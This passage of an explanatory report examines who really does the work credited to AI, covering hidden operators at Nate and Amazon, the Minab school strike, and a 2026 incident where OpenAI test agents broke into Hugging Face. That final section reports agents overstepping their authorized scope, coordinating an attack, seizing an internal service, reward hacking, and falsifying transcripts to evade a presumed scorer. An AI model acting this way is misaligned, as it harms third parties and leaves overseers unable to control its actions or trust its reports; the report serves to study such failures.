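Koopman would keep both measures, at-fault crashes and total harm per mile. If at-fault crashes fell while total harm per mile stayed the same, robotaxis would only have shifted the blame to other people. Before trusting the fault measure, he wants open methods, independent reviewers, and rules for handling shared fault, unresolved lawsuits and settlements in which nobody admits fault. The federal reports can't supply either measure on their own, because companies don't have to report mileage and no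 independent reviewer routinely assigns fault. NHTSA calls its crash-reporting order an early-warning mechanism and says it is not currently designed for comparing technologies. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

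## Services presented as automated but run partly by people

Tesla's remote operators appear in the federal crash record because cars they were controlling hit things. Companies in most other industries don't have to report human help, so hidden operators usually become known through lawsuits, leaks or journalism. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Presto, which sold automated ordering to drive-through restaurants, used outsourced workers on about 70 percent of orders.

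No survey appears to estimate how common such arrangements are. The investment firm MMC Ventures came closest in 2019, when it found no evidence that AI was important to the product at 40 percent of 2,830 supposed AI startups in Europe. But that 40 percent could include companies that sold ordinary software without hidden operators, and could omit companies that had hidden operators alongside excellent AI.

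### Nate's automation rate

Nate, a New York startup founded in 2018, offered an online shopping app. When a shopper tapped "buy", AI would supposedly choose the right size, enter the address and card details, and place the order on any retailer's website. The Information reported that Nate charged $1 for each purchase.

In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him. He has pleaded not guilty, so the government's account is still an allegation, though parts of it quote written messages.

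According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 about the failure rate "today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". He answered that automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. Those rates would mean that people handled at most 7 percent of orders, but the SEC alleges that they handled virtually all of them.

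Saniger qualified his answer by excluding declined cards and out-of-stock items and by assuming a user base that represented the whole world. The investor had asked about the present, which counts against the defense that Saniger was describing what the software could do in principle. Within five weeks of his reply, two venture capital funds each invested $4 million.

Nate raised about $34 million more in a round that closed in June 2021. That month an employee told Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) gives the rate as "effectively zero percent" and says hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate and told employees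 the data were a trade secret.

That figure covers only part of the company's history. In the fall of 2021, Nate added bots, simpler programs that could buy only from websites they had been trained on. The SEC says the app then began to complete a significant portion of purchases without manual work. Nate still relied on people, however. CBS News reported that the company set up a new call center after a storm hit the Philippines that October.

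Investors tried the app before investing. One fund's employee made a test purchase, which appeared to work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could fill those orders promptly. An order looks the same to the buyer whether software or a person enters the card number, so investors could not have learned who was doing the work even from many successful tests.

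Speed was a better clue. Saniger told one fund that an order took 10 seconds on average, but The Information found that some customers' orders went through hours after they tapped the button. An investor on the VIP list was unlikely to experience that delay.

The Information's 2022 article was the first to expose Nate publicly, and it probably understated how much hidden work people did. Two people with direct knowledge told its reporter that workers had entered the data for "a significant portion" of transactions in 2021. If the government is right, the share was close to 100 percent for at least the first half of that year. According to *The First Real Test* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Saniger allegedly responded to the article with a claim many AI companies could truthfully make, that Nate used people only to check payment risks, label data, help train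 the AI and complete purchases in certain "edge cases".

Nate closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars. They had inferred that it could handle many more purchases without hiring many more people, which was false while workers were typing in each order. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that a $250,000 bond allows Saniger to live in Spain. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first about AI disclosures to proceed toward trial instead of settling. In June 2026 the case was still at an early stage, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference set for November 5.

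### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops had working automation, but people dispute how much human help it needed. Customers identify themselves at the entrance, take what they want and leave. Amazon uses cameras and software to work out what each person took, then sends a receipt.

In May 2023, The Information's *How Amazon’s Big Bet on ‘Just Walk Out’ Stumbled* reported that more than 1,000 people, mostly in India, worked behind the scenes on Just Walk Out, Amazon's cashier-free checkout system. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. Scientific American notes that the 700 came from one anonymous source who had worked on the technology and gave it as an upper figure.

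Few people noticed The Information's findings until April 2024, when Amazon said it would remove the system from its American grocery stores. Entrepreneur then described the year-old findings as a report from "this week" and wrote that the cashiers "were off-site", watching shoppers on video. The Information complained that online media had distorted its story, but also noted that an Amazon executive had compared the technology to "magic" in a 2023 press release.

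*Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* reports that Amazon called the claim that people watched from afar "erroneous". Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave the company's fullest explanation in a Fortune interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. Kumar said the workers' jobs included labeling video to train the software and checking some purchases before the customer got a receipt.

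Video labelers watch recordings and mark who took which item. Engineers use those labels to improve later versions of the software. If all the labelers stayed home for a day, the shops could still send out receipts, but the software would improve more slowly.

The receipt checks are part of running the shop. When the software's confidence falls below a threshold, a person may look at the recording and decide what the customer took. Kumar called the idea of people watching shoppers in real time "beyond ludicrous", and he may be right, since a worker can review a clip after the customer has left. But the bill still depends on the worker's decision. If the bill includes a yogurt that the customer put back, the mistake could be the software's, the reviewer's or both.

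Kumar said people check only a very small percentage of purchases for receipts, but would not give the number. He acknowledged that Amazon had labeled a significant portion of early transactions in its large stores. Asked about a figure of 700 in 1,000, he said it "sounds high" and probably combined different kinds of work.

Both accounts could be roughly true. Suppose Amazon's workers labeled 660 of every 1,000 purchases for training and checked another 40 for receipts. The anonymous source could then truthfully report 700 reviews, and Kumar could truthfully say that 96 percent of receipts went out automatically. Some news stories also changed the unit from reviews to sales. For example, Ohio State University's *How does Just Walk Out know what I'm buying?* reproduces a report that 700 of every 1,000 sales needed review. One large basket might need several reviews, so 700 reviews could come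 from far fewer than 700 sales.

The original source reportedly said that the reviews were needed, which conflicts with Amazon's version. The much lower target also suggests that managers thought there were too many reviews, though they could have set it to save money on labeling. Amazon has the records that would settle the question, but it has a commercial reason to keep them private.

No customer is known to have suffered serious harm from these arrangements. The company described the technology as magic without mentioning the reviewers, much as an accident-free record leaves out the operators' corrections. The viral story then led readers to make the opposite mistake and believe that the AI was fake and that Amazon had dropped it for that reason. Kumar said Amazon made the change because grocery shoppers wanted to see a running total. He also acknowledged that the replacement "smart"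 carts cost less, and an Amazon spokesman added that new store layouts would have required significant retraining of the software.

Amazon continued to supply the technology to other companies. About 140 of their shops were using it in April 2024, and Amazon put the number at more than 360 in 2026, when it announced the closure of its own Go and Fresh stores. That growth would be surprising if people had to work out most of the bills, though they may work out a larger share than Amazon implies.

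### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

The story about Builder.ai was even less accurate. This London business sold custom-made apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha. After the company became insolvent in May 2025, posts spread the claim that Natasha had been 700 engineers in India pretending to be an AI.

The software engineer Gergely Orosz at first believed the viral claim that Builder.ai had faked its AI with 700 engineers. After speaking with former employees, he reported in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* (2025) that the company had built a code generator on large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. It also used hundreds of human developers, but they were building apps for customers, as developers at any outsourcing firm do. Although former employees have some interest in defending their work, their account is more plausible than the viral one,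 because human programmers could not imitate a language model that writes code within seconds.

There was already reason to suspect Builder.ai, because The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, that it exaggerated how much AI contributed to building its apps and that people did most of the work. The posts in 2025 went further and wrongly described the company as having no automation. They also drew attention to a supposedly fake chatbot and away from a better-supported explanation of the collapse, since the Financial Times and Bloomberg had reported that Builder.ai greatly overstated its sales.

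### Remote advice and remote driving

Robotaxi companies openly employ people to help their cars, but the public often misunderstands what those people do. Some give remote advice while the car's software stays in control. For example, a Waymo car that encounters a confusing set of traffic cones can send a question to a human assistant, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a path. The software still steers and brakes, and it can reject the suggestion. Others drive the car remotely, as Tesla's remote operators were doing when they hit a fence and a barricade.

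Whether a remote worker drives the car or only advises its software affects how one should interpret a crash. A crash caused by a remote driver's mistake may involve no software error, but if a remote assistant wrongly tells a car that a lane is open, both the advice and the software's decision to follow it may have contributed.

In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. Some of the assistants work in the Philippines, and some critics took this to mean that people there were driving the cars. That cannot be true of most of the fleet, because even if every assistant drove one car continuously, they would be driving only 70 of the 3,000 cars, or about 2.3 percent.

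The ratio of cars to human assistants does not show how often the cars need help, because one assistant might answer dozens of short questions in an hour. To judge how independent the software is, one would want to know the number of requests per mile and the share of requests in which the car could not continue without an answer or the answer was wrong, with each share counted separately. Without these figures, people could credit the software with assistants' judgments because of a long safe record, or give it too little credit after seeing a single photograph of a control room.

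### Who was writing on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents were supposed to write the posts while people only watched. People soon shared screenshots of agents founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and proposing to hide from humans. Some readers took these as signs of what AI systems do when left alone.

People could shape those posts by telling an agent what to write, giving it a personality that made certain topics likely, or posting through its account themselves. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind some 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to verify that an "agent" was an AI.

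Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human influence. Many agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check the site. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, and repeated human intervention should make the gaps between posts uneven. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of these gaps by their average. An agent that posted exactly every four hours would score 0, and one whose gaps varied widely could score above 1.

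| Score | Li's classification | Share of active agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li also examined six viral phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. After a 44-hour shutdown of the site, accounts that the method had classified as human-influenced tended to return first, as would be expected if their owners were paying attention and reconnected them.

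The method measures whether someone seems to have interfered with an agent's schedule, so it can misclassify agents in both directions. If a person told an agent to preach a new religion and then left it to post every four hours, the method would count it as autonomous. An agent that nobody touched could seem to have been interfered with if software errors or replies to a busy thread made its posts irregular. The 54.8 percent is therefore not the share of posts that people wrote. Li's results do make the most famous screenshots poor evidence of what agents would do on their own, but they don't show what the undisturbed agents were doing.

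### Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery

The same problem arises when a company credits a scientific discovery to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists adapted for editing genes. By early October, nobody had established what the new system does.

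Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

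If that is correct, it rules out one way the Copenhagen work could have reached the agents. It doesn't show how much Anthropic's own scientists steered them. The agents searched for nearly 20,000 agent-hours (950 × 21), but a biologist could have made the most important decision in a minute by telling them which family of enzymes to look at, or by picking one promising result out of hundreds.

If Mestre is right, some people would lose credit, and readers would overestimate how well Claude can choose a scientific question without help. Otherwise, the doubts take credit from a system that earned it. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by publishing the instructions it gave the agents, the times when people intervened, and the candidates the agents proposed before anyone chose among them.

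## The 2026 school strike in Minab

In another dispute about what Claude did, the most important records are military secrets. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, when about 260 students were there. The evidence points to American forces. Within days, people were asking whether Claude had picked the school as a target.

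Nobody has made a final count of the dead, most of whom were children. In March, The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reported at least 175 deaths, citing Iranian state media. In September, AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cited the same source for a lower figure, 168. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 deaths in two strikes that day, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd, which leaves about 156 in Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) puts the number at 157 or more, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff.

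### Early suspicion of AI

Claude was already in the news when the war began. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) traces the suspicion to reports that US forces had used Claude when they captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and to a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic forbids using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Trump administration had called its objections a "supply chain risk".

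On March 6, the news site This Week in Worcester reported a possible AI error. According to AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing*, the report suggested that an AI program had used archived intelligence to flag the school's position. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress then wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how much the military had relied on AI in its strikes.

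On March 8, The Philadelphia Inquirer's column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* argued that the debate about AI obscured the guilt of the Americans who carried out the attack. The next day, President Trump suggested without evidence that Iran itself might have hit the school with a Tomahawk cruise missile. Munitions experts had identified a Tomahawk in a video of a strike on a building near the school, but Iran doesn't have any.

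### What Maven and Claude reportedly did

The US military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. In the Guardian essay *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Baker (2026) explains that analysts previously had to move information between eight or nine separate programs to prepare a strike. Maven brings together satellite imagery, drone footage, radar and other data in a single interface. Image-recognition software finds and classifies objects and gives each identification a confidence score. An analyst can turn a point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks. The detection then moves through columns, one for each stage of the process. The system recommends a ranked set of options for which aircraft or missile to use, and an officer chooses from them.

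Palantir added language models such as Claude to Maven in late 2024, years after the system's main functions were in use. According to Baker, the models let analysts search and summarize intelligence reports in plain English, but they don't detect targets or match weapons to them. Baker relied on product demonstrations and training material, which show how Maven is supposed to work but not how analysts used it in Iran.

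Other accounts give the software a larger role. Anonymous sources told The Washington Post that Maven, which runs partly on Claude, suggested targets for the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, so The Decoder's claim may confuse Claude with Maven, or suggested targets with bombed ones. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, xAI's language model, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours. If those reports are right, Baker's description of language models as search tools is out of date or incomplete.

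Even the larger figures wouldn't show how the school became a target. For decades, the United States has prepared target lists for a war with Iran, and a former senior defense official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on one.

### From outdated data to a missed note

On March 11, The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault and that outdated targeting data might explain the strike. The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Futurism, officials told the newspaper that the bombing was "human error" regardless of how the military had selected the target. The Washington Post's sources confirmed that the building was on a US target list. One said the list described it as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the area.

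A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They based this partly on normal practice, in which the military usually chooses a fixed site such as a base well in advance, lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for a closer analysis of the images of this site, so the headline's "not AI" was more certain than the evidence justified.

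The Los Angeles Times later gave a more detailed explanation, which The Decoder summarizes. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

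In September, Bloomberg published officials' accounts of the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, lists the failures they described: old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Some headlines gave AI as the whole explanation. The article under one such headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), also mentions outdated imagery and staffing cuts. A French technology site's headline, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, named Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike, but its summary said only that excessive use of the system had contributed.

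The Pentagon has still not published its findings. On June 19, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry was in its final stages. Lawmakers demanded the results on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the document until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. O'Connor found that it was still unreleased on November 26.

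Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to The Washington Post in March. In a lawsuit filed that week over the "supply chain risk" label, Anthropic's lawyers noted, citing press reports, that the military had reportedly used the company's tools to attack Iran.

### What the evidence covers

Much of the case against the database comes from unnamed sources. The physical changes to the site are much better documented.

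| Question | Images, public findings or named sources | Anonymous accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Did the site look like a school? | Satellite images show a wall and separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area by 2017 | Some analysts noticed the changes |
| Did the missile hit the building by accident? | The UN mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact | The building was an approved target |
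| Did the military know its records were old? | A US government watchdog criticized the database system in 2020 | An analyst noted the change to this site in 2019 |
| Did Maven process this target? | Nothing public | Investigators found heavy reliance on AI, but the published accounts don't say what Maven did with the school's entry |
| Did Claude process any information about it? | Nothing public | Nothing specific to the school |
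| Who approved the strike? | Nothing public | The approver is usually a three-star commander |

The anonymous accounts mostly support one another, and they fit the satellite images. But several may come from the same few officials, who might rather blame an old database or new software than a commander. Reporters at different newspapers can repeat one person's version without knowing they share a source.

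### Was AI wrongly blamed?

Baker argues that the public debate focused on Claude because people had come to equate AI with language models. Whether a chatbot would obey orders or invent facts had little to do with a building that the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed as a military facility. The published evidence supports Baker's view of Claude's role. Nobody has produced a document or firsthand account showing that Claude selected the school, and the outdated listing is enough to explain the mistake.

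An older accident, which involved no language model, makes that explanation more believable. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American planners trying to hit a Yugoslav government office bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Baker writes that the State Department knew the embassy had moved, but the military's facilities database did not include the change. Reviewers relied on earlier reviews, so repeated approvals made one error look well checked. An analyst called headquarters with doubts on the night of the attack but could not name a specific concern about collateral damage, and the strike went ahead.

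The but-for test is less conclusive for Maven. If the school had been on an approved list for years, planners using older software could have sent the same missile to the same coordinates. But they might not have been able to prepare so many strikes for one day, and might then have left a building of minor military value off the schedule. Nobody outside the investigation can say how important planners thought the building was.

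Albergotti clears AI of blame and also argues that it probably would not have made this error, because software can quickly compare satellite images and search public information. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings, so an automatic check against such listings might well have flagged the error. But software that used only the military's target database would have repeated the database's mistake, so Albergotti's argument depends on a check that the military apparently did not run.

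In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo called human error the key factor and considered Claude unlikely to be the primary cause. Bo also noted that systems like Maven let planners choose which data to use and can flag old information. If planners ignored such a warning or failed to set one up, that would be a human failure in operating the machine, and it would be misleading either to blame the AI or to say it played no part.

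### Did speed prevent anyone from catching the mistake?

Baker blames the people who neglected the database and also those who made Maven fast enough for that neglect to be deadly. In exercises that began in 2020, 20 soldiers using Maven handled as much targeting work as about 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024, the goal was 1,000 decisions an hour, which is one every 3.6 seconds for the group, or one every 72 seconds for each soldier.

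In the fullest version of the argument, Woodcock and Dorsey say that AI shortens the time for each decision, increases the number of decisions and encourages people to trust what a polished interface shows them. Reviewers then tend to approve the system's output rather than question the intelligence behind it. International law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and this takes time. They accept that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but they claim that it carried the error into an attack and left people fewer chances to notice it.

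Some older evidence suggests that slower review helps. Baker cites a 2005 study in which John Fyfe, a US Air Force officer, examined the command center that directed air strikes in Iraq in 2003. When British officers led a shift, they reconsidered risks more carefully, and there were no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage. But they also worked under stricter rules about what they could attack, which could have produced the better record even if their reviews had been no slower.

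The evidence that the operation's speed and scale contributed to the Minab strike comes mainly from unnamed sources. Three people who knew the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets might not have been rechecked because the operation was so large and fast. Another said the volume of data could have overwhelmed the analysts responsible for updates. Bloomberg's sources later said the investigators' findings included compressed timelines.

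The dates make speed a less complete explanation. The site had changed by 2016, and the analyst's note was almost seven years old when the war began. The strike came about an hour into the bombing, so planners probably approved the target before the fighting started. The 5,000 targets that Woodcock and Dorsey mention average one every 69 seconds over 96 hours, but this is not how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many teams could work at once and some of the review would have happened weeks earlier.

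Extra time, too, would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look beyond the database. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the military used seven-year-old imagery. Pictures from 2019 should already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area if they were clear enough, so their age can't fully explain the error. Either nobody looked at them closely, or someone did and still trusted the label. A hurried review would make both more likely, but analysts had also missed the problem in calmer years.

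The argument about speed is strongest for the last two days before the strike, when reviewers should have checked the list again. A few minutes with a recent satellite image might have been enough to catch the error. The investigators may know how long reviewers had the school's file and whether they opened such an image, but the published accounts don't include either detail.

### What "human error" leaves out

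On the day the outdated data became public, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, said AI had cut work from hours or days to seconds. He added that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". His command declined to say whether AI had a role in the school strike.

If a person has to approve every attack, every mistaken attack will involve a human error, whatever the software did beforehand. Officials could therefore call the bombing human error before they had established how the military chose the target. They were probably right, but they did not say whose error mattered. As Elish found in aviation, when a rule gives a person final responsibility, that person can be blamed without anyone examining how much they could know or control.

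Several groups could have prevented the strike. Analysts could have corrected the entry, but the one who noticed the change recorded it in a tool that could not update the target list. Their managers had known about the wider problem for years, according to a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst in a Sky documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey describe. The former analyst said that internal rules required staff to recheck fully prepared targets every three to five years, but staff fell far behind and leaders considered this acceptable. Nobody has published the internal warnings, so the account depends on the former analyst's word, but it agrees with the watchdog's criticism in 2020.

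Officials also decided which software features to request. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features that would help protect civilians, and so don't get them. If AI only copies existing military tasks, Lewis said, it can speed up the kind of error that comes from unchallenged assumptions. Bloomberg's anonymous sources also pointed to staffing cuts, which Erfan says had gutted an office responsible for protecting civilians.

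The evidence therefore suggests that "human error" is an incomplete explanation. It is less clear whether the phrase has protected the people who built the process. No individual operator seems to have become the public face of the failure, as Vasquez did after the Tempe crash. Secrecy may have protected everyone involved, including commanders, database managers and Palantir, more than any description of the cause did.

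The UN mission held the United States as a whole responsible. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission considered the failure to update the database and confirm the target more than negligence, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. This was a finding of "reasonable grounds", not a criminal verdict, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. The evidence of knowledge is also hard to interpret, because an analyst's note in an unconnected tool shows that someone in the government knew about the change, but not that the officer who approved the strike did.

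Blaming only the institution could excuse that officer too easily. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do it. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. The military reviewed its targets before attacking Iran, but it has not said whether anyone ordered vetting.

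## The 2026 OpenAI intrusion at Hugging Face

The Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab, but OpenAI let outside researchers read about 1,300 transcripts after its AI models broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026. The transcripts include chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do, so researchers could compare OpenAI's instructions with what the models wrote about them.

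### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

On July 16, Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion. It suspected an AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out many steps by itself, but did not know who was running it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff noticed suspicious activity on their own systems on July 19. A day later, they compared evidence with Hugging Face and realized that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers.

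OpenAI announced the intrusion on July 21. It had been testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The company wrote that its AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline, "OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue", went further than the company statements quoted in the story, none of which includes the word "rogue". The Hill also wrote that OpenAI's agents "went rogue", and the Associated Press joked about the *Terminator* films, as the computer scientist Cal Newport noted in an essay on the coverage.

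In its first account, Hugging Face correctly suspected an AI agent and did not guess who was behind it. The July accounts were less accurate about the scale of the attack and the reason for it. On August 26, OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study dangerous behavior in AI models, published an analysis. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

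### The dispute over "rogue"

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that describing the AI as acting on its own drew some criticism away from OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, adding that the system had followed instructions in its prompt. Newport, writing in late July, also thought no agent had gone rogue. He argued that a model in a hacking test is built to get around network restrictions and break into servers, that language models often come up with odd plans, and that the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness".

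Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told the same newspaper that, as far as anyone could tell, the AI "did this hack all by itself". He considered it the most autonomous use of a language model for hacking so far. OpenAI later called the models' conduct "misaligned behavior".

The word "rogue" can imply that the models went beyond their instructions, and also that nobody could have been expected to stop them. Cools and Newport have good reason to reject the second implication, but they also reject the first, which is a separate question. Shea-Blymyer's account also includes people. He compared the test to telling a student to be as bad as possible, locking the door and leaving for the weekend, which raises questions about the teacher as well as the student.

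### Decisions by people

OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from its customers, because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do so. But the models also lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its public coding tool, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the public tool's software and instructions could cut the rate at which a model attacked systems outside its task by more than 99 percent.

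Some of the exercises were also impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might have no solution. OpenAI also gave some agents enough computing time to work for days, and found that agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board.

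Training had made the problem worse. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting results by forbidden methods. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original gained access to it, copied the answer and earned a reward. OpenAI did not intend to teach this, but the model's attempts to get around its limits became more frequent during part of its training.

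The company also had several chances to notice the problem before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | A team noticed at around this time, but OpenAI describes no intervention |
| June 27 | Security software flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue |
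| July 4 to 7 | Agents' activity made an internal service crash | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| July 19 and 20 | Security software flagged an attack on OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated, stopped the tests and connected the agents to Hugging Face |

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But the responders who handled the June 27 alert had already identified it. As with the analyst's note about the school in Minab, the information did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI had a program for monitoring chains of thought, but had focused it on employees' use of coding agents, not on research tests. The company believes that its current monitoring would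 have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Newport cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI of a possible "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were "unsurprised" when one happened. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's chronology shows that employees had already seen agents reach the internet, send each other messages and take over an internal service.

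### Did the models do what OpenAI told them?

The prompt itself is the strongest evidence against Cools's claim about it. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI instructed each agent to use one specified flaw in one target program, and warned the agent that it would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI did not instruct the agents to attack Hugging Face. Using the specified flaw was a requirement, although Newport had described the flaw as a suggestion and was right that models often ignored it in earlier tests.

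Many agents wrote that they knew this. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The researchers found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so a few agents may have misunderstood.

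The agents' attempts to hide what they had done are better evidence. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a solution that broke the rules, but OpenAI had set up no such check. At least 20 percent of the agents in the researchers' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of them. An agent that thought it had permission would have had little reason to hide its actions.

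Fear of the scorer also explains much of the attack. In July, Shea-Blymyer and Newport both described a model trying to get the answers to its test. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, while 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. They judged that about 60 were mainly trying to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's report, published the same day as theirs, still puts more emphasis on the search for solutions.

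Agents gave each other orders, which could support the "did what it was told" view. In the same group of 100, 25 joined partly because another agent had assigned them work or they were dividing up the job. OpenAI had trained its models to work together, and they may have treated these messages as legitimate instructions. Some agents would then be more obedient than they first appear, but the orders did not come from OpenAI, and the agents that gave them had the same task limits as the others.

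Calling the attack a choice by the models is reasonable in the limited sense that they could have acted differently under the same instructions. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this social engineering, or tricking a person into helping. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, and the researchers found none that tried to alert a human.

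### How independent was the evidence?

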